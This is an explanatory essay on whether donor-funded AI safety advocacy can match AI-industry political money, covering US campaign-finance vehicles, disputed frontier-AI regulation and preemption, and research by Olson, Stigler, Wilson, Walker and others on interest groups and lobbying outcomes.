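# Can philanthropically funded AI safety advocacy counter AI industry money?

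## What is the question, and how does money enter AI politics?

By the end of March 2026, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, had given $25 million to a committee that works to elect lawmakers friendly to the AI industry, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. A voter who worries about AI and wants stricter regulation has probably given nothing.

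There are many such voters. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, cited polling in which 69% of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". These voters have a diffuse interest, meaning that the stake is spread over so many people that few gain enough individually to pay for political action. Andreessen has a concentrated interest, which is shared by a few parties who each have enough to gain or lose to make paying for political action worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that the concentrated side has the advantage, because members of a large public can free-ride, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

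One way around this is for a group to rely on a patron, a large donor whose money takes the place of dues from the people the group speaks for. Patrons pay for much of the American advocacy on AI safety, which seeks rules and research to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The question is whether their money can counter the AI industry's.

### Three kinds of money

Philanthropic money comes from foundations or individuals who seek no commercial return from the policy. Industry money is political or advocacy spending by companies, investors or executives with a commercial stake in it. Andreessen's gift is industry money even though he gave as a private individual.

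Pro-regulation industry money comes from an AI company or its staff and supports stronger AI rules. The obvious example is Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI safeguards. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, also reported a personal gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

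Anthropic's money does not fit a simple division between philanthropic donors and industry. Counting it as philanthropy credits philanthropists with things a company paid for, while counting it as industry money overstates how much the industry spends against regulation. For example, the total of over $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes gifts from both OpenAI's camp and Anthropic. That is reasonable for a group that objects to corporate money in elections, but the figure is not the sum opposing regulation.

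Anthropic says the policies it backs are not for its own benefit, since they would bring companies like it more scrutiny. They would, but a rule that binds every large developer can still benefit the one best prepared to comply, or the one that markets itself as cautious. The technology critic Molly White told NPR, in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". (Anthropic financially supports NPR.) Nobody outside the company can settle its motives, but the definition depends only on the commercial stake. A victory won with Anthropic's money mostly shows that a divided industry can be beaten. It is much weaker evidence of what philanthropists could do against a united industry, or after Anthropic's interests change.

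### What money can buy

Funding research is the slowest way for donors to influence policy. They pay for papers, draft bills and expert testimony that legislators' staff draw on, often years later, so the effect is hard to trace. A quicker way is to fund fellowships that pay specialists' salaries while they work in congressional offices or federal agencies.

Lobbying means pressing officials directly, or urging the public to press them, over particular legislation. Companies lobby on a larger scale than charities. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to the reform group Issue One, though they lobby on much besides AI. Public advertising works by making an issue prominent enough with the public that politicians feel they must have a position on it. Litigation can enforce a law that officials neglect, or get a law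 struck down.

Election spending helps decide who holds office, and the adverts need not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA"; another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters would learn nothing about AI policy from either. But the winning candidate knows who paid, and the lobbyists arrive after the election. For that reason, the Campaign Legal Center treats election spending and lobbying as parts of one operation.

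### The legal vehicles

An AI company can use nearly all of these channels in its own name, with no limit on the total. Philanthropists are more constrained because large charitable fortunes tend to sit in private foundations, which face the tightest rules. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains these rules to Congress. Under the tax code, a 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and a private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that gets its money from few sources, often a single family. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" group. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

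| Vehicle | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | 20% tax on any lobbying spending | Banned | Public |
| Public charity (other 501(c)(3) groups) | Allowed within limits | Banned | Reported to the tax authority, not to the public |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Usually stay in the group's own records |
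| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Public |

The limits on charity lobbying are tighter than they look. A public charity can choose a numerical test that lets it spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. A charity that spends $5 million a year may therefore spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, of which at most $100,000 can go to appeals to the general public. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million a year. It would take about 51 charities of that size, all lobbying to the limit, to match what the four technology companies spent in 2025.

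Chung cites an estimate that under 2% of charities choose this test. The rest must keep lobbying to "no substantial part" of their activities. This standard has no fixed percentage, though courts have accepted shares between 5% and 20%.

The tax code defines lobbying narrowly. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with courts and agencies on matters other than legislation, so charities can sue and comment on regulations.

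Foundation money can also lawfully reach lobbyists indirectly. In an example from the Internal Revenue Service's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it does a little lobbying on state mental health law, and the foundation makes a grant without earmarking it for lobbying. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying. The law firm Adler & Colvin explains that foundations can support a specific project on similar terms if the project's non-lobbying budget is larger than the grant.

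In elections, however, neither a foundation nor the charities it funds may back a candidate, so the size of a foundation's endowment is a poor guide to how much its founder can put into a campaign. The founder has to use personal money, usually without a tax deduction.

A 501(c)(4) group is the usual next step. It may lobby full-time and do some campaigning, but the boundary between the two is blurry. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the IRS from spending money on new ones. A super PAC may campaign without limit and take money from individuals, companies and unions, under the rules in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money. Federal contractors may not give, including AI companies that hold government contracts themselves,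 but their executives may give personal money. Super PACs must report their receipts and may not donate to candidates, as PBS explained when the first ones appeared.

A serious donor uses several vehicles because they have different strengths. Suppose a philanthropist wants mandatory testing of AI models. Her foundation pays a university for research on the risks and gives a think tank an unrestricted grant, part of which ends up paying for a lobbyist. From her own account she gives to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies all year, and to a super PAC that advertises for a sympathetic senator. The public can find her name in the foundation's filings and the super PAC's, but probably not in the 501(c)(4)'s. If the 501(c)(4) passes some of its money to the super PAC, the super PAC's filings will list only the group as the source of that money.

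Both sides of AI politics already work like this. Leading the Future, the super PAC that received Andreessen's gift, had given $10 million each to two sister super PACs by mid-2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). NOTUS reported that Leading the Future had also funded an advocacy arm, Build American AI. On the other side, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), has ties to three super PACs, Axios (2026) reported in July.

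Anthropic (2026) said that month that neither of its gifts to Public First Action could go towards electing any candidate, a condition it had not spelled out when it announced the first gift in February. The condition restricts only Anthropic's money, and a group with $40 million in hand for public education can more easily spend its other donors' money on elections.

### What the two sides are fighting over

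Most of the disputed rules concern frontier AI, the most capable models, which come from a handful of developers. Disclosure rules are the mildest and would require companies to publish their safety procedures and, in some versions, report serious incidents. Liability rules would make developers pay, through the courts, for harm their models cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved from liability towards disclosure, partly in reaction to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Mandatory testing would require developers to check their models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside evaluators. Approval before release goes furthest, because a government agency could keep a model off the market.

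That last idea gained significant support in 2026. In July, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. By September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted AI firms to have a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The same draft bill would have overridden state AI laws.

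Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and it can cover all AI rules or only some. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, proposed fairly narrow preemption. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, it would displace new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but states would mostly keep the power to regulate how people deploy and use AI. In December, Transformer reported that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

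Supporters of preemption argue that a developer releases one model to the whole country and cannot sensibly build it to fifty specifications. An attack advert in a New York congressional primary warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Opponents argue that states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not, so preemption without a strong federal standard would leave less regulation than before. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt so much state law. Anthropic similarly says it opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

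### What it would mean to counter industry money

"Counter" could mean winning a law, which is the hardest standard to meet. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal AI law almost certainly needs support from both parties. Even if one passes, crediting philanthropic donors requires showing that it would have failed without them.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one because the Senate's 60-vote threshold helps whoever wants no change. On testing or approval rules, it helps the companies that oppose them. On preemption, safety advocates can win by stalling, because states have already passed laws and the industry needs Congress to override them. A donor who spends the same way in both fights could look powerful in one and useless in the other.

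Money can also keep candidates from being scared away from AI regulation. White thinks the super PACs care less about any single seat than about "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a side on regulation. A legislator who sees a colleague targeted with millions of dollars of attack adverts may drop the subject. Money spent supporting the colleague could weaken that threat, even if the colleague loses, as long as other legislators conclude that they would get support too. This effect is hard to observe, because much of the damage from the threat is that bills are never introduced.

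Matching dollars is the easiest version of the question to measure and probably the least informative. By mid-July 2026, Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million on the midterms and the super PACs around Public First had spent $16.6 million, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. These totals look fairly even, but they cover only election spending and don't separate philanthropists' dollars from those of Anthropic or its staff.

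## Why would a concentrated industry beat a diffuse public, and can a few donors change that?

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group usually free ride on a shared benefit instead of helping to pay for it, even when they all agree on what they want and would all be better off if everyone contributed. He was challenging a belief then common among political scientists, that people with a shared interest will naturally organise to pursue it.

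### When does anyone pay?

The argument is about collective goods, which are benefits that nobody in a group can be shut out of once one member has obtained them. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in the protected industry, and a law requiring safety tests for AI models is one for everyone an unsafe model might harm.

Call the value of the good to the whole group V, its cost C, and the fraction of the value that goes to one particular member F. That member's own gain is F × V, so a self-interested member will pay for the good alone only if

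F × V > C, which is the same as F > C / V.

Suppose a tariff is worth $100 million to an industry and takes $10 million of lobbying to get. A firm that would collect more than a tenth of the gain will pay for all the lobbying itself, and its competitors will benefit for free. If no firm has that large a share, none will pay for the lobbying alone.

Even a firm that does pay will buy less than would be best for the industry, because it counts only its own share of each extra dollar of benefit. The smaller firms then add nothing, since they already have more than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He found a trace of it in the National Association of Manufacturers, where about 5% of the members contributed about half the money.

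Olson sorted groups by how their members fare in this calculation. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost, so the group will probably get the good without organising. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice whether the others are contributing. Such a group may or may not act. Each firm may keep paying because it expects the others to stop if it stops. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether one member contributes. Olson concluded that such a group will not act, however much it stands to gain, unless something compels or rewards its members individually.

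He called these rewards and penalties selective incentives because they treat people who contribute differently from people who don't. The American Medical Association offered doctors a journal they needed for their work and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister group for teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely by selling medical insurance and travel to older people. Neither case shows that the members cared much about the lobbying.

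Industries seldom need such devices, because most contain only a few firms. In a congressional index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. But Olson thought an industry was strong mainly on narrow questions where it was the only organised party. He considered business as a whole a latent group, which had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws. By the same reasoning, AI companies should do best while AI policy is an obscure technical subject, and worse once it divides the country and draws in unions, churches and other groups that already exist for different reasons.

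The theory depends on whether any one member stands to gain more than the cost. That gain, F × V, need not shrink as the group grows, so the common summary that "small groups beat large ones" is only roughly right. A group of 330 million people would be privileged if one of them cared enough and could afford the cost.

### A worked example

Suppose that a $50 million campaign can shift the odds of a law passing by five percentage points. All the numbers here are invented.

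A firm that would lose $3 billion if a law passed can expect to gain by spending $50 million to cut the odds of passage by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, so the firm comes out $100 million ahead on average.

Suppose a citizen would gain $100 if the law passed. A campaign for it that raised the odds by the same 5 percentage points would be worth $5 to her. If she gives $20 to that $50 million campaign, her own expected return is about one five-thousandth of a cent, so she is better off keeping the money and hoping that others give.

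With 330 million citizens in the same position, the law is worth $33 billion to the public, 11 times what it would cost the firm. The campaign raises the public's expected gains by $1.65 billion and would cost 15 cents per person, but a self-interested public still doesn't fund it.

Even a very high personal stake may not make a gift worthwhile to the giver. Suppose the citizen believes the law would certainly save her life, and she values that at $10 million. Her $20 gift is then worth 20 cents to her. Her stake would have to reach $1 billion for the gift to be worth $20. Olson allowed, in a footnote on utopian movements, that people who expect a practically infinite benefit might rationally contribute even in a very large group. Some people who fear human extinction from AI may reason this way, but few voters do.

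If a wealthy donor would also gain only $100 herself but values other people's gains at about 3 cents on the dollar, the $1.65 billion is worth about $50 million to her, and she will pay for the whole campaign. In the formula, C / V is 0.03, so valuing everyone's gains at 3 cents on the dollar gives her the same incentive as personally receiving 3% of the public's gain, which is the combined stake of 10 million citizens.

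A donor can pay for one campaign more easily than she can match the firm's spending. Each further $50 million probably moves the odds by less than the last. The firm will keep spending as long as another $50 million improves its odds by more than about 1.7 percentage points, while a donor who values a dollar to others at 3 cents will stop once it buys less than 5 points. To match the firm dollar for dollar, she would have to value the public's gains at about 9 cents on the dollar, because 9% of $33 billion is roughly the $3 billion the firm has at stake. In theory, five firms that each had $3 billion at stake and acted separately would together spend only about as much as one, because they would free-ride on one another. To spend more, they would have to agree to share the cost, which they can do through a jointly funded super PAC.

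The weakest assumption is the five points, since the evidence that political spending changes outcomes is much less clear-cut than the example suggests. The $100 is also the donor's own estimate of what the law is worth to each citizen, and nobody in the example checks it. If the law would leave the public worse off, she would, by the same arithmetic, still spend $50 million on it.

### What an industry wants from government

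In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will out-organise scattered consumers. Stigler added that an industry usually prefers rules that keep rivals out, hold back substitute products or fix prices to cash from the state, because new firms will enter to share the cash. As a rule, he wrote, the industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

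One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when road haulage was beginning to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many lorries, where good roads were common, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries.

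On Stigler's account, voters let industries win political favours because informing themselves takes more effort than it is worth to them. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies and wins hardly any grateful voters. An industry gives politicians "votes and resources" in return for favours. A philanthropist who wants to compete can easily supply resources, but has few votes to offer.

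Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he said the results were "not robust". In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Richard Posner (1974) called the economists' version of "capture" the most promising theory but saw significant weaknesses in both its reasoning and its data. A later critique in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which is now closely associated with it.

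Sam Peltzman, another economist, gave the theory a less absolute form in 1976. In his model, a politician sets an industry's price and wants as much support as possible. Raising the price wins support from the industry by increasing its profits, but it angers consumers and loses their support. The politician raises the price until the support gained from one more small increase equals the support lost. The resulting price normally lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price the industry would choose. The industry rarely gets everything it wants because consumers, though badly organised, still vote.

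In Peltzman's version, a donor can make progress without winning. Anything that makes voters angrier about a favour to industry shifts the politician's compromise away from industry, so a campaign can fail to pass its bill and still make the industry's next request politically harder to grant. This progress is hard to measure because nobody sees the deal the politician would otherwise have made.

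AI companies mostly want fewer rules, so Stigler's reasoning applies most directly to the rules that some of them support. Safety tests that cost the same for every developer would be a minor expense for Anthropic and a serious one for a start-up. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Peltzman makes the same point about rules that may do good on balance. He says that large drug companies can absorb the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and that the cost of complying with the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of business. Confining the rules to the most capable models exempts start-ups, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic backs the rules to hold back smaller rivals, but a start-up loses the exemption when it catches up.

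### Who pays and who benefits

An obvious problem with Stigler's theory is that governments do pass laws that industries hate. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson addressed this by asking separately who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics, such as labour law, with unions against employers | Client politics, such as a tariff |
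| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

Olson and Stigler mainly describe client politics, in which the winners are organised and the losers barely notice. Mandatory testing of AI models belongs under entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of developers would pay and almost everyone would benefit. That imbalance seems to favour the developers, but Wilson argues that such laws can pass when a policy entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to rouse public feeling and put the industry on the defensive. In the standard example, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacked the safety of American cars. General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law that year.

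Preemption without a strong federal standard looks more like client politics, because developers would gain a great deal while each member of the public would lose a little protection. But state legislators would also lose power, and they are few, organised and well connected in Washington. Safety advocates therefore have natural allies on preemption that they lack on testing.

Wilson's categories depend on how people perceive a policy's costs and benefits, and those perceptions can change. If AI companies convince voters that testing would put them out of work or give China the lead in AI, the costs will no longer seem to fall on only a few firms. Much of the advertising in such fights is meant to change which box of the table a policy seems to belong in.

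Public anger also fades faster than an industry's interest. After a law passes, companies still have lawyers dealing with the agency that enforces it, while the voters who demanded it have moved on. Steady funding for advocates is most useful at this stage, and the public rarely provides it.

### Entrepreneurs and patrons

The political scientist Robert Salisbury proposed in 1969 that groups form much as businesses do. An organiser invests in a set of benefits and offers them to members at a price. The group lasts as long as members think the benefits are worth the dues and the organiser gets enough in return to continue. The benefits can be material, like insurance, social, like good company, or what Salisbury called expressive, meaning the satisfaction of standing up for something. Expressive benefits would explain the $20 gift in the worked example, because a donor who enjoys giving benefits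 even if the law fails.

Olson was dismissive of explanations of this kind, warning that no behaviour could contradict a theory that counts every satisfaction as a benefit. In a 1971 appendix he welcomed the idea of the entrepreneur but held that, in a very large group, an entrepreneur succeeds only by inventing selective incentives. He did concede to the economist Richard Wagner that politicians looking for votes may propose laws that help people who have no organisation.

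Neither idea quite explains the growth of American citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) looked for an explanation in their finances. He sent questionnaires to 913 national associations concerned with public policy, leaving out trade unions and individual companies, and got usable answers from 564. He found that citizen groups drew on outside money and that few relied on selective incentives. For example, only about 15% offered members insurance.

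| | Trade and professional groups from the profit-making sector | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Had outside financial help to start | 34% | 89% |
| Share of 1980 revenue from dues | 77% | 36% |
| Share from outside gifts and grants | 3% | 43% |

The outside help came mostly from wealthy individuals and foundations, along with government agencies and established groups. Individuals took the most risks. Among groups with individual backers, 42% had started with them as their only kind of patron, compared with 16% for foundations and 13% for government. Of the citizen groups founded by 1945, 17% started with foundation money, compared with 39% of those founded later. Walker concluded that which groups exist at any time depends largely on which patrons are available and what they are willing to fund.

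The survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980, so it doesn't show how many started without a patron and shut down. It also can't separate the effect of the money from the patrons' skill at picking groups that would have survived anyway. Still, 89% is very high, and it suggests that the AI safety movement's dependence on a few large donors is ordinary for a cause of its kind.

Industry groups also have patrons, although they are hard to see in the accounts. Walker noted that the average member of the US Chamber of Commerce paid about $265 in dues in 1981, while a handful of large corporations paid more than $75,000 each. Many professionals had their employers pay their dues. Groups on both sides commonly rely on a few rich backers, but the difference is that corporations expect a commercial return.

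Walker also found that groups often form after laws pass instead of bringing them about. More than half of the 46 groups representing the elderly in his sample formed after 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A first AI safety law might also lead to new groups by creating auditors, inspectors and officials whose jobs depend on it. If so, the cause would need donors most at the beginning.

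### What can go wrong with patrons

A patron who funds a group solves its free-rider problem, but also decides alone what the group will work for. Even a donor who sincerely cares about everyone may have different priorities from most people. Someone worried about AI causing a catastrophe in ten years will not necessarily fund work on the job losses or scams that trouble voters now. In Walker's survey, 46% of the groups with government funding wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of the rest. He took this as strong circumstantial evidence that agencies fund groups that already agree with them. It doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, but patrons can still shape a movement by choosing which groups to fund.

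A patron can also leave. Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing American student movement, grew from 150 activists at its 1962 convention to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, with over 300 full-time field workers. Its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. When the group turned revolutionary, the union stopped funding it, and the staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once. Internal conflict was already breaking up the movement, so the loss of funding was probably not the only cause. But dues from 20,000 members were not enough to keep the organisation running, which suggests that a large membership may not protect a group that loses its main funder.

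Several patrons are safer than one, provided they don't all depend on the same source of wealth. Gifts from the staff of a single AI company could all stop at once if its share price fell or its management changed its mind about regulation. Patrons can also harm a group while still funding it. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967, after revelations that the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding it for years.

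The problem that takes longest to appear is that a group with a patron has little need to recruit members, who are expensive to find and argue with the leadership. The group hires analysts and lobbyists in Washington instead of building local branches that could put pressure on senators. The political scientist Theda Skocpol has made this criticism of American climate groups. In Stigler's terms, such a group has resources but no votes. It may win while the subject is technical and legislators want expert help, but then have no members to mobilize when the industry fights back in public.

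Mass membership is also an imperfect measure of public support, since millions of people joined a lobby for the elderly to buy insurance. Many of the groups that patrons created would probably not have existed without them. It is fairer to criticise what the patrons chose to fund. Donors can fund local organisers, although their results are harder to write up than a policy paper.

### Does the public lose as often as Olson implied?

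Gunnar Trumbull, a political economist at Harvard Business School, disputes an assumption behind much of this argument. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argued that diffuse interests win policy fights quite often, citing cases from consumer protection, retailing, credit, medicines and farming in several rich countries. He argued that industry's wishes shaped European farm policy and American drug regulation less than people usually suppose.

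Trumbull's explanation is that it is harder to persuade officials that a demand is legitimate than to organise, and concentrated interests are at a disadvantage in persuading them because everybody can see what those interests stand to gain. Companies therefore look for partners who can plausibly speak for the public. Policy tends to come from what he called legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and some firms unite around a story about the common good, such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to something they need.

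Case studies of this kind can show that Olson's rule has many exceptions, but they cannot easily show how often it holds, because they cover only fights that took place. Olson's most telling examples were people who "suffer in silence", such as migrant farm workers, who had no lobby and so left no campaign to study. Olson and the case studies could both be right if diffuse interests do well once somebody has put their case on the agenda and badly when nobody does.

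On that reading, donors matter most at the start, by paying for someone to raise the issue. After that, Trumbull's argument implies that their money can both help and hurt. It buys research and staff, but a safety group's main advantage over an AI company is that it has nothing to sell, and opponents can use a rich backer to cast doubt on that. Similarly, a coalition that includes Anthropic looks less like an attack on the whole industry, which should reassure cautious legislators, but it also lets critics point to a commercial motive.

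## Does the side with more money usually win?

The richer side wins about half the time in Washington lobbying, according to *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the most extensive study of American lobbying. The team picked 98 issues at random from those with active lobbyists between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to hearing tests for newborns. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, worked out who was on each side, added up each side's money, staff and connections, and followed every issue for four years.

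On the 64 issues where lobbying budgets could be compared, the side that spent more won 52% of the time. The side that gave more to election campaigns won 47% of the time. Across the whole study, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large, with 27 significant shifts and 13 modest ones.

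### Why did money seem to matter so little?

This is partly because rich and poor groups often lobby together. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association opposed ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and no paid staff. But ACT UP was one of many groups on its side, so the two coalitions were much closer in resources than the two organisations were. Congress dropped the provision the activists wanted, but President Clinton then put it in place by executive order.

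Money also attracts opposing money. On issues where one side had a lot, the other usually did too, and only 19 of the 98 issues were badly lopsided. Money looks more useful in those 19. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had a large advantage. Challengers got some change in five of the twelve where they had one, not much better than the 40 in 98 for all issues. After the team adjusted for other factors, moving from a weak resource position to a strong one raised a challenger's chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect had vanished for challengers and weakened for defenders.

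If two sides' money mostly cancels out, removing one side's money could change the result a great deal, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that a donor can safely stay out. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, argue that business does well when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents can't afford to contest every issue.

The sample also contains only issues that people were already lobbying on. Baumgartner told Derewicz (*In the lobbies of congress, money matters*) that polls at the time showed the public worried about unemployment, yet no lobbyists were working to increase jobs. He thinks money matters most in getting an issue onto the agenda, and that existing policy already reflects what wealthy groups won in the past.

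The president's support mattered more than money. Lobbyists on the winning side shared the president's view 78% of the time. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

Business also won more often against labour unions (nine of eleven issues) than against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations (nine of sixteen). These samples are small, but they don't suggest that citizen groups have no chance against business.

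### Do contributions buy votes?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, considering what government decisions are worth. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed that the puzzle remained after three decades of rising campaign costs. Defence contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. If donations bought policy at that price, companies would give far more. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies didn't have a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives directly to candidates within legal limits. Only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum.

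"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) found that contributions have very little effect on how members of Congress vote. It reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC money and congressional votes, and in three out of four estimates the money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected one. It also analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing the member with someone from the other party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when each legislator's score was compared only with the same legislator's scores in other years.

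On this view, most political giving is a kind of consumption, like giving to charity. People give because they care about politics and enjoy taking part, a motive that resembles Salisbury's idea of expressive benefits.

That is a reasonable account of 21 million people giving an average of $115 each, but it is less convincing for a super PAC with a few corporate backers. Super PACs didn't exist until 2010. Votes are also the last stage of lawmaking, so these studies miss any influence on what a bill says or whether it gets a vote. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists other channels that are harder to observe, including corporate charity, political connections, public advocacy and election spending that hides its donors.

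There is better evidence that donors get more access to officials. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the liberal campaigning organisation CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members who would attend had given to political campaigns, but CREDO Action told only some offices, chosen at random, about this. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often in the offices that were told.

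Because the choice was random, the result can't be explained by lawmakers meeting people who already agree with them. But getting a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, and an office may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the organisation was serious about the bill. The result also may not hold everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled requests for public records and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. A citizen group ran the congressional experiment, so whatever advantage donors have is open to safety advocates as well as companies.

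Money spent on persuading voters usually has little effect in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, and estimated that the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. The main exceptions were contact long before election day, whose effect wore off, and campaigns that worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters when the opponent held an unpopular position. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and post, so they are weaker evidence about television advertising, on which super PACs spend heavily.

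### Whose opinions become policy?

Another approach is to compare the policies people wanted with the ones they got, without looking at spending. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used surveys about 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether each policy was adopted within four years. They concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had almost none. Newspapers reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy.

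Rich and middle-income people mostly agree, and Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that this makes it very hard to tell whose wishes influence policy. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, held that ordinary people may win only because richer people happen to want the same thing. If so, the public relies on wealthy patrons. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this made little difference in practice. He calculated that, among policies affluent people strongly favoured, only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the total, would have been different if middle-income people had got their way equally often.

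Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since found a flaw in one of the main tests. To separate the affluent from the poor, Gilens looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Among those, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Gilens's selection also means that support for these policies is relatively high among the affluent and relatively low among the poor. Pooling them with the policies the poor preferred therefore makes affluent opinion look like a better predictor of success than it is, and poor people's opinion look like a worse one.

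Enns checked this by simulating a country in which the affluent and the poor had the same influence, 0.164 on his scale. Gilens's method estimated their influence at 0.49 for the affluent and about zero for the poor. But correcting the flaw doesn't show that policy treats everyone equally, because when Enns simulated a country in which only one group had influence, the corrected method wrongly found that both did.

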